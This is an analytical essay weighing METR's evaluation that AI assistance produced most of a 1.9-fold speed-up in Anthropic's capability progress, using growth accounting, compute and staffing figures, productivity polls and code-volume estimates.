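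If training compute grew no faster than before, better algorithms must account for the whole increase, so their contribution must have risen more than 1.9-fold. The table shows this for two assumed growth rates of training compute.

| Growth of training compute | Points a year from compute | Points from algorithms before | Points from algorithms after | Speed-up of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
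| 1.55x a year | 2.9 | 11.1 | 23.7 | 2.1x |
| 4x a year | 9.0 | 5.0 | 17.6 | 3.5x |

The change in Anthropic's research was therefore probably larger than the headline figure suggests, and any explanation has to account for that larger change.

METR's finding concerns training compute, so more compute for experiments could still have helped. But if experiment compute has a weight of two thirds in research input, raising its growth from fourfold to fivefold a year would add only 16% to research input after a year. Experiment compute would have to grow about twelvefold a year, instead of fourfold, to speed up algorithmic progress 2.1-fold in that time, even if progress rose in full proportion to research input.

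### Hiring, data and breakthroughs

According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a wave of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up, but none of them can explain why it has lasted.

Public figures suggest that hiring added far too little research input to explain the change of pace. Anthropic's prospectus implies that its workforce grew about 2.5-fold in a year. If it would otherwise have grown 1.6-fold, the company ended the year with 56% more staff than it would have had. With a labour weight of one third, that adds about 16% to research input.

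A breakthrough or a new source of data can be treated as a one-off rise in θ, the term in the Jones law for how well research works. In the earlier example, where research input triples every year and both exponents are 0.5, doubling θ immediately doubles the pace of algorithmic progress. The pace then falls to 1.4 times the old one after a year and 1.2 times after two, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. A lasting doubling therefore needs further breakthroughs or faster growth in research input.

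One year is a short time to test this. Averaged over the first year, algorithms in the example improve 1.6 times as fast as before. If algorithms supplied nearly all of Anthropic's progress, that speedup would be within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the index alone can't rule out a single breakthrough. Anthropic's internal records of algorithmic efficiency might rule one out if they show a steady stream of gains instead of one jump.

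An earlier speed-up also lasted, and AI research labour probably played little part in it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the public index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024 and continued at that pace. It notes that this roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. A new training method can apparently raise the pace for well over a year, perhaps because developers need that long to scale it up. This is the best reason to doubt that a speed-up is due to AI assistance just because it lasts.

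### How METR reached 80%

With the other explanations weakened, METR attributed most of the remaining speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research. It thinks that other causes played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. Interviewees told METR that AI helps mainly by assisting human researchers, although fully autonomous work may soon matter more.

Readers can't reconstruct the 80% because of the redactions. Arguing by elimination also attributes to AI the effect of any cause that METR overlooked or underestimated. METR had more direct evidence, such as the interviews and the records of spending on agents, but it doesn't show how much slower Anthropic would have been without AI.

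If the pace stayed at about 1.9 times the old one throughout the year, the estimate also implies that other causes faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew. That is possible, since the effect of a breakthrough fades. But with so few models, METR may not have been able to detect a dip in the pace after the other causes faded and before AI's contribution made up for them.

| Claim | What readers can check | What they must take on trust |
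|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index rose 1.9 times as fast | Published scores, including some for unreleased models | Anthropic's testing and scoring |
| Training compute was not the cause | Estimates of total spending | METR's reading of the compute records |
| Hiring, data or a breakthrough can't explain the duration | Rough staff totals | METR's reading of the internal research records |
| AI supplied about 80% | Staff polls and code volume | Most of the reasoning |
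| No major obstacle is in sight for 12 months | Little beyond the conclusion | The analysis of possible obstacles |

In the growth accounts, the 80% is an input effect if agents' work counts as research labour, and a productivity effect if only people and chips count as inputs.

### The disagreement with Anthropic's August report

In August, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post about the risk report that Benzinga covered, notes that Anthropic found its capabilities growing at an increasing rate, but not yet at its policy's threshold of double the "pre-AI-assisted rates of progress".

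In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed low catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR also said that the public version of the risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, writing that the threshold appeared to have been crossed.

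Part of this disagreement may come from the choice of comparison. If Anthropic's pace rose from 14 to 26.6 points a year and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without that extra help would be 16.5 points. The current pace is about 1.6 times that figure and 1.9 times the historical pace. But AI was already helping a little before October 2025. If it had raised the old pace by 20%, the current pace would be about 1.9 times what it would be with no AI help at all. Anthropic could therefore be close to a doubling by either comparison, and the data are too imprecise to show whether it has reached one.

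McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that is hard to determine precisely. He said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where the company stands relative to its policy.

### Why staff reports of 12x mean little

In informal Slack polls, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, the estimate for Claude Mythos 5 was half that. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

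In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and had cited its own research on how poorly people answer such questions. In a 2025 METR experiment, software developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. This shows that self-reports are unreliable, but it does not show that the 12x figure must be wildly wrong, because those developers had weaker tools and less practice with them than Anthropic's staff have now.

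Even an accurate report of 12x would be weak evidence of how much faster the company as a whole works, because the work AI doesn't speed up limits the total gain. If AI makes half of the work on a project 12 times as fast, the project moves only 1.8 times as fast. For a company to work 12 times as fast overall, the part AI doesn't speed up can be at most 8% of the original work.

The volume of code gives another estimate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and their output is the geometric mean of their code and their other work, then producing eight times the code with the same amount of other work multiplies their output by √8, or about 2.8.

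This result barely depends on how easily code can replace other work. Productivity rises 2.7-fold with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and 2.9-fold with an elasticity of 2. If code is a poor substitute, AI must make coding about 23 times as fast before researchers write eight times as much code, and they then have more time for other work. If code is a good substitute, a speed-up of about fivefold is enough to produce the same increase, because researchers spend more of their day coding.

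The calculation depends on how useful the code is. If AI agents need twice as many lines for the same function, the real increase is fourfold and productivity doubles. If half of the remaining code is also for minor jobs nobody would have bothered to do by hand, the real increase is twofold and productivity rises by 41%.

Staff who work faster also have to share the same chips as before. The next table shows how much faster algorithmic progress would be under two possible weights of labour, if its pace rises in proportion to research input.

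| Gain in staff productivity | Labour weight of one third | Labour weight of one half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 1.1x | 1.2x |
| 2.8x | 1.4x | 1.7x |
| 4x | 1.6x | 2.0x |
| 12x | 2.3x | 3.5x |

In the two compute scenarios above, AI would have had to make algorithmic progress 1.7 or 2.3 times as fast to account for 80% of the increase in Anthropic's pace. That would require staff to be between 3 and 13 times as productive. The code figures for the second quarter suggest a gain at or below the bottom of this range, while the October polls suggest one near the top.

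Anthropic later reported in its prospectus that it produced 45 times as much code per engineer in the third quarter as in 2024, which would imply a 6.7-fold gain in productivity by the same method. Productivity seems unlikely to have more than doubled in one quarter. The baselines differ, and staff may have let agents write far more code of little value. AI could also help in ways that these measures miss, for example by suggesting better experiments or making programs use chips more efficiently. The public evidence is therefore compatible with METR's 80%, but also with a much lower share.

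### Was the old pace too slow, or the test too easy?

METR acknowledges that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace was 25% above the measured baseline, the speed-up would shrink from a factor of 1.9 to 1.5. The public index gives little evidence of such a slow period, because almost all of the time from March 2024 to October 2025 came after the general speed-up of April 2024. Anthropic's own progress could still have been slow while the best models from all developers improved quickly.

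The AECI also measures tasks whose results are easy to verify. As with other benchmarks of this kind, Anthropic's models may have improved less at work that calls for judgment, and METR accepts that the index could exaggerate the real gain. The 1.9 figure may therefore not apply to such work, but this doesn't rule out faster improvement on the tasks METR measured.

Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that the rate of AI progress was not climbing. The public index fits his view, having risen a steady 14 points a year since late 2024. Some of the difference between his conclusion and METR's results comes from Anthropic's unreleased models, whose scores METR published after he wrote. A developer that started behind could also speed up without changing the pace of the best public models. METR's results are therefore good evidence against Naam's claim as it applies to Anthropic, but the 1.4 estimate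 suggests he may be closer to the truth about the industry.

METR doesn't seem to have been looking for the result it found. Zvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

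### What would it take to diagnose a slowdown?

Training compute would be much harder to rule out as the cause of a slowdown than as the cause of the speed-up. To explain the speed-up, training compute would have had to grow at an implausible rate. For Anthropic's pace to halve from 14 points a year to 7, growth in training compute would only have to fall from 4-fold to about 1.4-fold. A late data centre or a change of priorities could cause that, so the evaluator would need to know exactly how much compute the developer used in training.

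A moderate slowdown might not be detectable. If the index were as imprecise as it was in METR's main estimate, a pace measured at 75% of the old one would have an interval of roughly 60% to 110%, which includes 100%, or no slowdown. A halving of the pace would be clear, with an interval of about 40% to 75%. Scoring more models would narrow these intervals, so an evaluator should also score intermediate versions that the developer never intended to release.

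An evaluator without records of experiment compute and of the agents' work could also mistake the effect of restricting agents, for example after a security incident, for falling returns. Anthropic could test the role of agents by withdrawing them from randomly chosen teams for a few weeks and comparing those teams' progress with that of the other teams. METR's 80% estimate would be easier to trust if Anthropic had done this.

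To diagnose a slowdown, METR would also have to be surer about what limits research, because identifying the limit would be most of the diagnosis. It saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, but it changed its view several times as it got more information, and it isn't confident in the conclusion. That uncertainty matters less in a study of a speed-up, where it mainly affects the forecast.

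METR's access has improved since it began this assessment. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access to internal systems similar to what its own risk-assessment teams have, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question. METR still has no access to model architecture, which could keep it from telling whether a particular method has stopped yielding gains.

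In a slowdown, a developer would also have different reasons for secrecy, because signs of falling returns can put off investors, whereas the details of a speed-up can help competitors. As a compromise, it could publish each input as an index, with the first quarter set to 100. Growth accounting needs the growth rates of inputs rather than their absolute size, so outsiders could check the split between inputs and returns without learning how many chips or researchers the developer has.
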